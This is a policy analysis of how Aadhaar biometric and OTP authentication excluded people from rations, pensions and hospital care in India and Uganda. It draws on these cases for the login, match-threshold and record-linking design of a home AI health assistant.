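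In Jharkhand, the researchers found no more exclusion in places with poor mobile coverage, but that finding may not carry over to health assistants. The state had given 15% of shops a machine that stored fingerprints and uploaded them later, and a shop needs a connection in only one place. A patient who asks a question from her bed needs a signal at home, and she needs it for the whole conversation if the language model runs on a distant server.

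### When the login records decided the deliveries

The second phase of the reform was supposed to produce the savings. Until July 2017 the government sent each shop enough grain for every registered family, whatever the dealer had handed out the month before. From then on it used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain the dealer should still have, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. The researchers call this reconciliation.

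The state's grain deductions went wrong because it counted undistributed grain from the day each machine was installed. If a dealer hands out 85% of his grain each month and sells the rest on the side, after eight months the records show 120% of a month's supply in his storeroom, so the government sends him nothing. But he has already sold that grain, and his customers go without. Dealers in the areas that received machines first had 11 months of such records. On average, the government held each of these shops responsible for more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain, over twice as much as in the areas that started later.

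In the first month, the value of the rice and wheat sent to the early areas fell by 37%. Dealers absorbed about two-thirds of this cut and families the rest. The share of households that received nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas and by 4.3 points in the later ones. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 1.7 million more people went without rations that month, or 1.2 million if the districts outside the experiment received their machines late. Dealers and families hated the change, and the state paused it after four months, then restarted it in August 2018.

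Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the phase two result comes from comparing each area with its own earlier trend rather than from random assignment. The researchers also checked sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and found no similar drop. Random assignment still provides some evidence, because it had determined which areas had the longer records, and those areas suffered more.

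A health service could repeat this mistake if a ministry counted successful logins to its assistant to decide how many nurses or helpline staff each district needs. A district where many people fail the login would look like one where few people need care, and the district would lose staff. This is an inference from the ration shops, but the mechanism is the same, which is a reason never to use login counts as a measure of need.

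### Whether to blame the check or the transition

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi had surveyed 890 households with a colleague in June 2017 and concluded that the same reform caused "pain without gain". They think the experiment confirms this. Identity fraud was never the main problem, because at most 3% of ration cards belonged to people who did not exist. Dealers stole mostly by giving customers short weight, which a fingerprint check can't prevent, or by keeping a customer's whole ration and altering the records to hide it. Meanwhile the check shut out widows, old people and manual workers.

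They also reject the claim that reconciliation made the policy work. In their view, the apparent drop in theft in July 2017 was a one-time recovery of grain that dealers had already taken, and families bore about half of the cut over the four months. They describe a widow whose fingerprints don't work. Before reconciliation, the dealer might give her rice anyway, since he lost nothing by it. Afterwards he had to account for every kilogram, so he had a reason to send her away.

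In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar fully agreed about the first phase, and accepted that their articles for the public should have made clear that only this phase was a randomised experiment. But they stood by the finding that theft fell, since nobody had offered another reason why deliveries and theft should both drop in the same month, and only for the reconciled goods. Dealers had anticipated the fall in theft. In the areas that got the machines early, they expected the bribe for a new shop licence to be 72% lower.

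Muralidharan and colleagues blame the harm on how the state managed the change, because it gave dealers no effective override and held them responsible for grain they no longer had. They estimate that if the state had ignored those past shortfalls, theft would have fallen by about three-quarters and families would have lost nothing. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. Muralidharan and colleagues also contrast Jharkhand, where the aim was to save money, with Andhra Pradesh, where they had earlier studied smartcards and where officials let people who failed the check collect their money anyway.

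Muralidharan and colleagues have the better argument about July 2017 itself, because the comparison with sugar and salt is hard to explain away. But Drèze and colleagues are right that four chaotic months can't show what a lasting policy would achieve. Muralidharan and colleagues concede that the long-run effect can't be fully known without further monitoring.

Researchers disagree about how much theft the reform prevented, but they agree that the ID check alone shut out people who were entitled to food and saved nothing. The second finding matters more for a health assistant, because theft of medical advice is rarely a problem.

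Muralidharan and colleagues expect the harm from linking ration cards to Aadhaar to shrink as more cards are linked. By May 2018 more than 99% were linked, partly because the state had cancelled unlinked cards. The harm from a health login would have no such end point. People lose SIM cards, move, age and marry, so someone who could log in last year may not be able to this year. The ID itself can also be cancelled. The Wire reported that at a public hearing in Jharkhand in 2018, a worker at a help centre claimed that many Aadhaar cards had been cancelled.

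### Who is most likely to drop out

Old people and manual workers are the most obvious group, because age and rough work wear down fingertips. ThePrint reported on an old woman in Rajasthan whose 1,000-rupee pension had stopped because records listed her as dead. Her family took her to a government service centre at least four times, but the scanner could not read her fingers. The village head certified in writing that she was alive, but she still did not get the money. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University reported that scanners in Uganda failed on fingerprints worn away by years of manual labour. One older woman there was told that the system could not capture her photograph because her hair was grey.

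An assistant that texts a code avoids the fingerprint problem, but pensioners also lost out when they had to link Aadhaar to other records. In October 2016 the administration of Khunti district in Jharkhand stopped paying pensions to people who had not linked Aadhaar to their bank account and the pension list. The Quint's *Excluded by Aadhaar* reports that some of them linked it later and their payments resumed, but they never received the payments they had missed. Others were still trying, or had given up. The Quint gives no count, so the case doesn't show how common this was.

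A link can also exist but be wrong. *Done by Aadhaar* (Drèze, 2018) describes Vimla Devi, a widow in Khunti whose monthly pension of 600 rupees stopped reaching her bank account after September 2017. Officials told her they were paying it regularly, but the money was going to a mobile wallet she had never heard of. The system recorded a success every month. Similarly, if a patient's health account is tied to an old phone number, messages about her test results could go to somebody else.

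Mismatched spellings can break the link too. The Wire described a survey of Jharkhand's most vulnerable tribal groups in which one woman was Fagani Devi on her Aadhaar card and Bhagni Devi in her bank book. Drèze, who took part in the survey, thought this might be why her pension had stopped.

Some disabled people may have no Aadhaar number to link. Firstpost reported on Reema, a disabled woman in Jharkhand who had never enrolled because her family had no way to take her to an enrolment centre. Her disability pension of 600 rupees a month had stopped three years earlier. A survey in her district found that 11% of pension holders had lost their payments, but that figure covers all pensioners and has no comparison group. A face check adds another barrier, as it did for the acid attack survivor who could not blink for her bank. An assistant on a phone could be more useful than a clinic to people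 who can't easily travel, but only if they can open the account from home.

There is less evidence on migrants, and some of it suggests that a login could help them. A labourer who buys a new SIM card in the city where he works may no longer receive his Aadhaar codes, but the ration studies did not measure this. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that online authentication could let tens of millions of migrants collect rations outside their home villages. An account could similarly let a migrant's medical history follow him to a new clinic. So migrants might benefit most from a working login, but also be among the first to lose access when it fails.

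The closest evidence on women whose husbands have their registered phone again comes from Uganda. A woman in Kayunga district told researchers that a health centre had turned her away twice because she had no national ID card. Staff said she could bring her husband's card, but he was away, so she went home and used herbs. An Indian woman who needs a code sent to her husband's phone would depend just as much on his being there. To find out how often this happens, an operator has to ask women directly, preferably without their husbands in the room.

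### Refusals at Indian hospitals

Some Indian hospitals have turned away patients who could not show Aadhaar. In February 2018 a woman gave birth outside the emergency ward of the Civil Hospital in Gurugram, near Delhi, after staff refused to admit her to the labour ward. Her husband said that staff had demanded a copy of her Aadhaar card for an ultrasound, according to Scroll.in's *Gurugram*. The hospital suspended a doctor and a nurse. Ohrie (2018) reported in *Absence of Aadhaar card forces woman to give birth outside OPD* that the hospital's management denied the missing card was the only reason. The state government then ordered hospitals not to delay or deny treatment to patients without Aadhaar or any other ID, according to Medical Dialogues.

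The family did not want to file a complaint. If the case had not reached the press, the hospital's records might have shown nothing.

Privacy International's *28-year old domestic worker denied abortion* describes a woman who was legally entitled to an abortion but was turned away by a reputable government hospital because she had no Aadhaar card. She went to an unqualified local practitioner and then needed a blood transfusion in hospital. Fifty-two public health organisations and individuals signed a statement demanding that governments stop linking Aadhaar to health services. MedBound Times' *Telangana Woman's Pregnancy Turns Into Hospital-to-Hospital Struggle Without Aadhaar* describes a more recent case, that of Rekha, a pregnant woman from the nomadic Beda Budaga Jangam community in the southern state of Telangana. She said several government hospitals had refused to admit her without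 Aadhaar. Her family couldn't afford a private hospital.

Khera (2019) argues in *Aadhaar* that people are routinely excluded from services, including hospital care. Surveys support her on pensions and rations, but the public evidence on hospitals consists mostly of single cases that reporters happened to hear about, so nobody can calculate an exclusion rate from it. The cases do show that staff will ask for Aadhaar even when no rule requires it, and that women in labour are among those harmed.

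A nurse can reverse these refusals when she sees that a patient is in pain, and an official can order her to. A login screen will reject the same patient every time, and nobody at the hospital will know that she tried to log in.

### Uganda's national ID and health care

Uganda has required a national ID for health care on a larger scale. It introduced the ID, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, mainly for national security. In 2019 the health ministry began to announce that patients would need it at public health facilities. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, ISER and Unwanted Witness, draws on conversations with 263 women and older people, 162 health workers and administrators and 34 local officials in six districts between November 2020 and May 2021.

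One calculation from official figures put the share of Ugandan adults without a national ID card at between 23% and 33%. Of the health workers surveyed in public facilities, 71% said patients had to show a card, compared with 30% in private facilities. Patients described being "chased away". Staff at one health centre told a pregnant woman who was bleeding that they would not treat her until she showed her card. Another woman, Grace, had left her card at home, a kilometre and a half away. She was too weak to make the trip twice, so she went home and bought malaria tablets from a drug shop the next day.

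Many health workers did not enforce the rule. One health centre relaxed it after the number of patients fell. Another became flexible after staff sent a mother home for her card, her child began to have convulsions, and a crowd gathered at the hospital. A software login would keep enforcing the rule unless somebody built in a way to relax it.

Some patients got around the rule by borrowing a card. Mary, a widow, borrowed one from someone she knew so that her child could get medicine. Borrowing a card does little medical harm in a paper system, but with an assistant that reads linked records, a strict check could push people into deliberately using the wrong file, which Meena did by accident.

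The researchers chose places and people to understand exclusion, not to measure it, so their interviews can't show what share of patients clinics refused. The share of adults with no card is an estimate of how many were at risk. The government disputes the wider charge of exclusion. Two of the organisations and a third group sued the government in the High Court in April 2022, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. The Attorney General replied that there was no evidence that the ID requirement had excluded older people from the state's cash grant, Biometric Update reported. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice puts the number of people over 80 who could not get the grant at 50,000 or more, out of about 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with that reply.

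Five years later, in September 2026, 10 million people were still unregistered and 5.4 million printed cards had not been collected, according to ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026). Correcting an error could cost up to 200,000 shillings, about 57 dollars, in a country where 7 million people live on less than about a dollar a day. The ID remained compulsory for vital public services. Uganda's percentages don't apply to India, where far more people have a number, but the uncollected cards show why registration totals are a poor guide to who can prove their identity when they are ill.

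### Building the estimate

An operator can get a usable estimate before launch without a study as large as Jharkhand's. The simplest method is to visit about 200 people from each at-risk group and ask each person to try every step, even after one fails. Because the same people try every step, the results show how far the failures overlap, and the operator doesn't have to multiply percentages from different sources. With 200 people, a measured failure rate of 10% means the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

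The people sampled should come from a ration list or an electoral roll, plus some who are on neither, because users of an existing app have already shown that they can log in. The operator also needs to ask how the people sampled get health advice now, as a baseline. In the parts of Jharkhand that had no fingerprint check, 15% of households received no rations in a given month. Without that comparison, a researcher would have blamed the check for every household that went without rations where it was used.

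The table gives starting values where evidence exists. The operator should fill in a separate copy for each group and treat an empty cell as unknown, not zero.

| Step | Groups to test first | Expected loss | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an Aadhaar number | Nomadic people; disabled people who can't travel to enrol | 7% of everyone in Jharkhand in 2017; probably more in these groups | Muralidharan and colleagues, then home visits |
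| Has a linked health account | Poorer and less educated people; women and children, counted one by one | About a third of Indians | Official count of accounts, then home visits |
| Has the registered phone to hand | Women who share a husband's phone; migrants with a new SIM card | To measure | Send a test code and note who receives it |
| Has a signal | People in remote villages | To measure | Try the assistant at home, in the evening as well as by day |
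| Passes the check | Manual workers; old people | To measure | Supervised attempts, counted by person and not by scan |
| Is willing to log in | People with HIV or another stigmatised condition | To measure | Offer the assistant with and without a login and compare use |
| Gets through every step | Each group separately | To measure | The same people, followed from the first step to the last |

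## Choosing the identity check and setting how strict it is

An operator that requires an Aadhaar login for some function can choose which methods to accept, how many tries to allow and how often people must log in again. It can't choose how closely a fingerprint or face has to match, because UIDAI makes that comparison. The operator never sees UIDAI's matching threshold, but it affects how many of the operator's patients fail the check.

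### From a fingertip to a "Yes"

Suppose a retired mason visits a clinic to open his health account. He gives his Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a scanner, which takes a picture of the ridges, a step called capture. If the finger is dry, dirty or badly placed, the picture is poor and the device may ask him to try again.

Software then reduces the picture to a template, a list of the points where ridges end or fork. Since February 2023 scanners have had to send the image along with this list, which helps UIDAI spot fake fingers, according to UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). UIDAI then does a one-to-one check, comparing the mason's finger only with the record under his own number. The comparison gives a similarity score, and if the score reaches a preset threshold, the answer is "Yes".

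No two pictures of a finger are identical, so the mason's score changes from one try to the next. A stranger occasionally scores well by luck. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the mason more often. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Threshold | False matches (strangers who pass) | False non-matches (right people who fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
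| 60 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 70 | 0.01% | 8% |

Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 logins come from impostors. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 stops four more impostors and rejects about 50 more legitimate users, or about 12 for each impostor stopped. Raising it from 50 to 60 rejects 220 legitimate users for each additional impostor stopped, and raising it from 60 to 70 rejects 5,500. A bank might accept even that last ratio if an impostor could empty an account. Health records need protecting too, but a threshold strict enough for cash withdrawals may be too strict for someone who wants to see their own blood test.

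UIDAI has had weak control over the companies that do the matching. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India reported in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) that UIDAI did not penalise its main contractor when the biometric systems missed their agreed service levels. The auditor recommended penalties for high rates of false matches and false non-matches.

Operators may soon have more control over face checks. In September 2026 UIDAI released a face authentication kit that lets banks run the check on their own servers, according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026). If UIDAI offers the same kit to health services, an operator should ask who sets the match threshold and whether the operator can see the match scores.

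### What the official success rates count

In March 2018, UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services failed 12% of the time. The success rate had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, although it had risen for private services such as banks and phone companies, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. The Quint reported that Pandey also said UIDAI counts an authentication as a success even if it follows several failures on the same day. If UIDAI calculated the 88% this way, the figure leaves out failed scans that were followed by a success that day.

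UIDAI gave the Comptroller and Auditor General of India much lower fingerprint success rates per transaction, at 70–72% in 2016-17 and 74–76% in 2019-20. The auditor noted that UIDAI had not shown how it arrived at these rates.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is responsible for UIDAI, told parliament that biometrics had matched in 90.9% to 95.0% of transactions in every year from 2013 to March 2018. Its reply, *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), also cited a 2012 pilot with 98% accuracy for fingerprints and 99% for irises. The ministry argued that a "No" is not a failed authentication, because it correctly reports that the submitted data do not match the record. That definition does not count it as a failure when a mason gets a "No" because of a worn fingerprint.

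A third set of figures, also from the 2018 court case, gives failure rates of 6% for fingerprints and 8.54% for irises. Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication* describes these as shares of unique Aadhaar numbers, which would mean people, but Firstpost describes them as shares of transactions. The fingerprint rate is out of 616 million, which is a plausible number of people but also close to one month's transactions at the time, so the total doesn't show which description is right. If it counts people, 37 million of them had failed the fingerprint check.

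The newest official statements give no success rate. PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a government press release from March, lists reasons for failure, such as poor connectivity, mismatches, invalid codes and faulty devices, and says UIDAI's measures have helped to ensure "seamless delivery" of benefits. In 2022 an MP asked about a failure rate of over 18%. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer, *Failure of Biometric Authentication* (2022), neither confirmed nor corrected that figure.

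UIDAI has publicised how much face authentication is used. It launched the method in October 2021 and ran 1.02 billion face checks in the year to March 2025, more than four times as many as the year before. The running total passed 2 billion on 10 August 2025, according to PIB's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025). That November, pensioners used face matching for almost 60% of the digital certificates that proved they were alive, according to PIB's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). People clearly find it convenient, but a billion checks could include a great many failures, and the 60% would not include pensioners who gave up on the app and went to the bank instead.

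### Why 75% can mean two different things

The auditor's figures are for transactions, but an operator needs to know how many people can't get in. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose each try succeeds 75% of the time, independently of the others. If the app allows three tries, the chance of failing all of them is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%. With five tries, about one person in a thousand would be left out.

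If 5% of people can never match and everyone else succeeds 79% of the time, the success rate on the first try is still 75%, because 0.95 × 0.79 is 0.75. After three tries, 5.9% of people are left out, made up of the 5% who can never match plus 0.9% who failed by chance. More tries can't bring this below 5%. In a district with a million users, an operator who assumed that every try had an independent 75% chance of success would expect 16,000 people to be left out after three tries, but the actual number would be 59,000.

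The second case is closer to how Aadhaar works. During Aadhaar enrolment, the operator could make a "forced capture" after four failed attempts to get a good print. UIDAI told the auditor it allowed this to include more people. These people did get a number, but a bad print on file makes every later check harder. UIDAI also said it couldn't tell from its own systems why a given check had failed. In 2018-19, people paid for 22.3 million voluntary biometric updates, nearly three-quarters of the total. The auditor took this as a sign of many failed checks and questioned the fee, since the people paying it weren't to blame for the bad prints.

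Failed attempts can also be harmless. According to The Quint's *UIDAI CEO Tries to Authenticate His Aadhaar, 19% of Attempts Fail*, 5 of 26 attempts on Pandey's own number had failed, including his only biometric one, and he presumably lost nothing. Other failures are faked. ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue* describes bank agents who deliberately entered mismatched details, because the rules allowed a manual payment after more than five failures, and then pocketed the money. Nobody has much reason to fake a failed login to a health assistant, so its failures should be genuine more often than those at a payment counter.

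An operator can also reduce the number of users who fail the identity check, without changing the threshold, by requiring it less often. If each check has a 2% chance of failing and the assistant requires one every month, about 22% of users will fail at least once in a year, assuming the failures are independent. If it requires one check and then relies on a PIN, 2% will fail the check.

### Four methods on a phone at home

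The Aadhaar methods grew up around counters, where a clerk has the equipment. A patient at home has whatever phone is in the house.

| Method | What she needs | Who is most likely to fail | How somebody can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time password | Any phone with the registered SIM | People with a new number; women whose code goes to a husband's phone; people who can't read the code | Anyone holding the phone can pass; a caller can talk her into reading out the code |
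| Fingerprint | A certified scanner | Manual workers; old people; anyone who has locked their biometrics | A copy of her print |
| Iris | A certified iris camera | Some older people; people with eye disease | Copying is very hard, but a relative can pressure her |
| Face | A smartphone with a camera and a signal | People with an old photograph; people who can't see the screen or follow the prompts | A photograph or video of her; a relative who looks like her |

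UIDAI accepts biometrics only from certified devices, according to PIB's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), so the sensor that unlocks a phone cannot be used for an Aadhaar fingerprint check. UIDAI and IIT Bombay, an engineering university, are developing a way to capture fingerprints with a phone camera, but this was still a proof of concept as of the 2024-25 annual report.

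Iris cameras are even scarcer, with about 250,000 in use in 2024-25, or one for every 5,400 Aadhaar holders. UIDAI says that iris scans succeed more often than fingerprints, but they did worse in the 2018 court figures, possibly because clerks used them for people whose fingerprints had already failed, who tend to be older. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee heard in 2025 about both labourers' worn fingerprints and older people's iris mismatches. Fingerprint readers and iris cameras make sense at a clinic where a worker can help people open accounts, but neither can be how people log in to an assistant they use from bed.

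That leaves the code and the face check. On a basic phone only the code is possible, and the patient has to read it and type it in, or read it out during a call. Face checks are getting easier on smartphones, where users have been able to complete one inside a single app since September 2026, according to *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox* (Macdonald, 2026). UIDAI's own Aadhaar app won't help people with basic phones, because signing up takes an Android or iOS phone, a SIM card and a face check, according to the help text on UIDAI's *Parliament Questions* (2026). The app does let holders update their mobile number, which could help someone like Meena, whose code goes to a dead SIM, if the sign-up accepts her new SIM and her face matches.

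Offering both a phone code and a face check helps less than it seems, because the same patients may fail both. Suppose 15% of patients can't receive the code and 15% can't pass the face check. If the two problems were unrelated, only about 2% would have both. But a woman whose husband takes their shared smartphone out all day can't use either method. If half of those who fail one method also fail the other, 7.5% of patients are left out.

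Each extra method also gives an impostor another way in, so a login that accepts any of several methods is only as secure as the weakest. At home, the likely impostor is a relative who knows the patient's Aadhaar number and can pick up her phone. A code sent to that phone won't stop him. A face check might, unless he holds the phone up to her and tells her to look at it. Requiring both checks would be more secure, but in the example it would shut out between a fifth and a quarter of patients. A PIN known only to the patient would partly address the same threat.

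A health assistant used at home could reasonably accept either a code or a face, let the patient choose, and ask only once. Official policy may discourage this, as ThePrint reported that UIDAI's plans for 2026-27 include a target of 70% for biometric authentication in e-KYC. An operator who adopted that target for home users would push them towards the face check, which needs a more expensive phone.

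### Old photographs and living faces

A face check compares the camera's picture with the photograph on the Aadhaar record, which may be more than eleven years old. UIDAI had issued more than 800 million numbers by March 2015, and anyone in that group who hasn't updated their photograph since then has a reference picture at least that old. Children must renew their biometrics between the ages of 5 and 7 and again between 15 and 17. The ten-yearly update for adults covers their identity and address documents, not their face.

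If Meena, who is 28, has followed the rules, her latest compulsory photograph was taken when she was 17 or younger. Her face has become less round since then, and pregnancy may have changed it again. This matters because the nutrition programme also matches the faces of pregnant women. To replace the photograph, she would have to travel to an Aadhaar centre.

The app must also check that it is looking at a living person and not a printed photograph or a video on another screen. This liveness check may ask the user to blink or turn their head, or it may judge from the image alone. It adds a second way to fail. If 97% of people pass the match and 97% pass the liveness check, 94% pass both. Somebody who can't blink, like the acid attack survivor whose case reached the Supreme Court, will always fail a check that requires blinking. Brown (2026) argues in *A biometric system can be accurate and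 still fail an accessibility test* that even a highly accurate system shuts people out if they can't give it a usable picture or recover by themselves after a failure. A blind man may not know that his face is half out of the frame, and spoken prompts would help him more than a better matching algorithm.

Independent tests show that the accuracy of face matching also varies with age and sex. A large 2019 study of software from many companies, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that false matches were more common among women than men, and among the oldest and youngest people. Differences in false non-matches were smaller. Algorithms have improved a lot since then, and UIDAI built its own, so these results can at most suggest where to look for problems. One possible problem is that in a shared household, a young woman's sister or an old woman's sister-in-law may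 pass as her more easily than an average stranger would.

Before relying on face checks, an operator should ask UIDAI for the false non-match rate at the threshold it uses, broken down by age, sex and age of the photograph. If UIDAI won't provide it, the operator can estimate it roughly from its home visits before launch, provided the testers note when each person last updated their Aadhaar photograph.

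### When the machine has failed and the person has not

Some authentication failures have nothing to do with the patient. Outages disrupted Aadhaar authentication for 54 hours and 33 minutes between January and September 2023, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI defends Aadhaar authentication uptime as system passes 100B transactions*, which also mentions delays in sending codes. That is under 1% of the time, but an outage affects every user at once. The system handles about 100 million authentications a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

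An app that shows "Authentication failed" for every problem will lead people to respond in the wrong way. An old woman who sees it during an outage may pay for a trip to an Aadhaar centre when she only needed to wait an hour. A man whose fingerprint will never match may try again every day for a week. UIDAI's responses include technical details that an app can use to tell such cases apart. UIDAI has also been testing a service that lets partners check whether its system is up, which the app could do before asking for a fingerprint.

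| What happened | What the patient should read or hear |
|---|---|
| UIDAI's system or the network is down | "The ID service isn't working. Nothing is wrong with your Aadhaar. You can ask your question now and log in later." |
| The camera got a poor picture | "The picture is too dark. Turn towards a window and try again." |
| The code has not arrived | "We sent a code to the number ending in 41. If you no longer use that number, choose another way in." |
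| The patient has locked her biometrics | "Your fingerprint and face are locked. Unlock them in the Aadhaar app, or use a code." |
| The picture was good, but the answer was "No" | "We couldn't match your face to your Aadhaar photo. This can happen if the photo is old. Choose another way in, or ask your question without logging in." |

Aadhaar holders can lock their biometrics to prevent fraud, and this lock is easy to overlook when a fingerprint check fails. A government reply to the Parliament of India in August 2025 named it as a cause of fingerprint failures. Someone who locked their biometrics and forgot will fail the check however many times they retry.

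None of the messages should accuse the patient. A "No" can mean an impostor, but the ministry's own list of causes also includes a badly placed finger and a mistyped number, and for a health assistant these must be far more common. The messages should be in the patient's language and short enough to read aloud. The operator should also log each cause separately. Recording outages as "No" would attribute server faults to patients' fingerprints, and leaving them out would overstate how many people can get in when they need to.

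### Testing UIDAI's reply

UIDAI acknowledges that checks can fail. It told the auditor that a first fingerprint attempt may fail and later ones succeed. Pandey told the Supreme Court that 100% success was impossible but that nobody would lose benefits, because officials could use a one-time password or enter the person in an exception register and serve them anyway, according to Scroll's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible*. UIDAI defended its 2018 failure figures the same way, Bar and Bench reported, saying that failure does not mean exclusion because the law requires services that use Aadhaar to have procedures for exceptions.

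The auditor quoted a finance ministry survey from 2016-17 in which estimates of authentication failure ranged from 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh to 49% in Jharkhand. Yet the Jharkhand experiment found that the share of households receiving no ration rose by only 2.4 percentage points, so most people whose scan failed must have got their rice in the end. But a ration household can send another member whose fingerprint scans more reliably, while a patient using a health assistant has only her own finger or face, and an exception procedure exists only if the operator has built one.

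UIDAI could test the part of its reply about retries with records it already has. If tries were independent, the success rate would be the same on every try. If some people can never match, the rate falls with each try, because they make up a growing share of those still trying. In the example where 5% never match, the rate is 75% on the first try, 63% on the second and 36% on the third. UIDAI could publish its own rates for the three tries without naming anybody. It should also follow each Aadhaar number for at least a month and count how many had at least one failure and no successes.

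UIDAI's records don't cover the second half, about alternative methods. UIDAI doesn't know where an authentication took place and doesn't collect its purpose, so only the service can tell whether a woman who got a "No" then received her rice or her medical record. A health operator should therefore record, for each person who starts a login, the methods she tried, why each one failed, and whether she got in, got help another way or left with nothing. It should report those who left with nothing by age, sex and type of phone. It also needs a shorter deadline than UIDAI's same-day rule. Under that rule, a patient with chest pain who fails at nine in the morning and gets in at eight in the evening would count as a success, but the operator should count her as a failure.

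## Connecting each person to the right medical record

Meena got dangerous advice because she opened her mother-in-law's profile. A patient who opens her own profile can also get advice meant for someone else, because a login doesn't check whether the records hospitals attached to her account are hers.

### How a record gets attached to an account

*From Infrastructure to Impact* (Kommuru and Agarwal, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with people in government, start-ups and health companies to describe how hospitals link and share patient records. A hospital attaches each visit's prescription or test result to the ABHA number the patient gives. When another hospital wants the file, the patient gets a notification in her health records app, checks how long the access will last, and approves the request. An AI health assistant would probably have to request access the same way.

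A clerk who picks the wrong patient from a list can attach Meena's blood test to a stranger's record, and a clerk in a hurry may not attach it to any record. In Rajasthan, hospital software automatically opens an account for patients at the front desk, yet fewer than 20% of accounts are linked to an electronic health record. Kommuru and Agarwal blame incentives that reward enrolment but not use. The government pays 20 rupees for each new account, and they would rather it paid for linked records. Patients also often miss the notification, and doctors in public hospitals find it quicker to repeat a test than to fetch the old result.

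Some people probably have two accounts. Kommuru and Agarwal report large numbers of duplicate account creations in the government's dashboard data. If a woman's penicillin allergy is recorded only in an account she opened in 2021, and the assistant reads one that a hospital opened for her last year, it will find no allergy.

Mismatched names and birth dates can break the link to a health record, as they can to a pension. India's Ministry of Education told parliament that 208,903 students in Maharashtra had failed a check of their details against Aadhaar, or 1.2% of completed checks. Adults whose hospital files go back decades would probably fail more often. If software requires an exact match, some of their records will stay unlinked, but allowing near matches will sometimes link them to a stranger's record.

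### A maternity payment that needs three databases to agree

The Pradhan Mantri Matru Vandana Yojana (PMMVY) is a national scheme that pays cash to pregnant women and new mothers. The scheme's portal holds a woman's application, and UIDAI holds her biometrics. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) keeps a list of which bank should receive money sent to each Aadhaar number. If her number is missing from that list, the scheme can approve her application but have no bank to send the money to.

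Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat*, reported figures that the government gave the lower house of parliament on 7 August 2026. They show that 613,633 beneficiaries had an Aadhaar number missing from NPCI's list and 529,554 had failed a biometric check. Some women may be in both groups, so the total is between 613,633 and 1,143,187. In Gujarat, bank link problems were more common than failed biometric checks (93,572 cases against 60,108), while in Jammu and Kashmir slightly more women had failed the biometric check.

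The scheme had 8.05 million first-time beneficiaries in 2024-25, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway*. The number of women waiting equals 8% to 14% of that, but this is not a failure rate, because the backlog may have built up over several years. The ministry also removes a woman from the list once her bank link or authentication goes through, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 4.1 Lakh PMMVY Applications Approved in Jammu Kashmir Since 2023* (2026), so the number leaves out women whose problems have been fixed, however long they waited for the money.

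The minister responsible has denied that technology reduced the number of beneficiaries, noting that first-time beneficiaries had risen from 7.2 million in 2019-20. Her figures are consistent with the later ones, because a scheme can grow and still leave a million women unpaid.

The ministry now verifies Aadhaar and bank details automatically when a woman registers. A health service could similarly test each link at the hospital counter, while the patient is there to confirm that the name on the screen is hers. The test matters more for health records than for payments, because a mother knows when her money hasn't come, but a patient has no reason to notice that last year's scan is missing from an account she seldom opens.

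### What the auditor found in the PM-JAY database

In *Report No. 11 of 2023*, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) examined patient data in the PM-JAY insurance scheme. Staff had registered 749,820 people under the phone number 9999999999, 139,300 under 8888888888 and 96,046 under 9000000000. In total, 985,166 people shared these three numbers, which staff had evidently entered just to fill in the field.

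Those entries are at least easy to spot. Another 185,397 phone numbers each had between 11 and 1,000 people registered to them, and 1,455 had more than 1,000. Using the lowest possible figure for each group, at least 4.6 million people, or about 4% of registrations, shared a number with at least ten others.

Staff use the phone number to find a member who arrives without her card. If a whole hamlet has registered under the shopkeeper's number, the clerk may have to choose between two women called Sunita Devi. The National Health Authority agreed with CAG and said its new software would limit how many families could use one number. That should stop made-up numbers, but a family without a phone will still have to use someone else's number.

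CAG also found 157,176 PM-JAY identity numbers that each appeared on more than one approved registration, about 366,000 registrations in all. The authority replied that the number was unique within each state and that the system had combined it with a state code. This works as long as every program uses both. An AI assistant that ignored the state code could merge the records of a patient in Bihar with those of a patient in Kerala.

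Tamil Nadu had linked 4,761 cards to seven Aadhaar numbers, one of which was twelve zeros. The authority blamed the state's computer system and urged it to move to the national one, which checks Aadhaar numbers with UIDAI. Outside Tamil Nadu, CAG's summary mentions only 18 Aadhaar numbers with two registrations each, which supports the authority's view that the check prevents the crudest errors.

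The check did not correct the rest of the record. The scheme used the 2011 census to decide who was eligible, and the census's gender field was blank in 14.7 million cases. One beneficiary's birth year was 1814 in one column and 1984 in another. An assistant reading the first column would calculate an age of over 200, and if the gender field were blank, it could not tell whether to ask about pregnancy.

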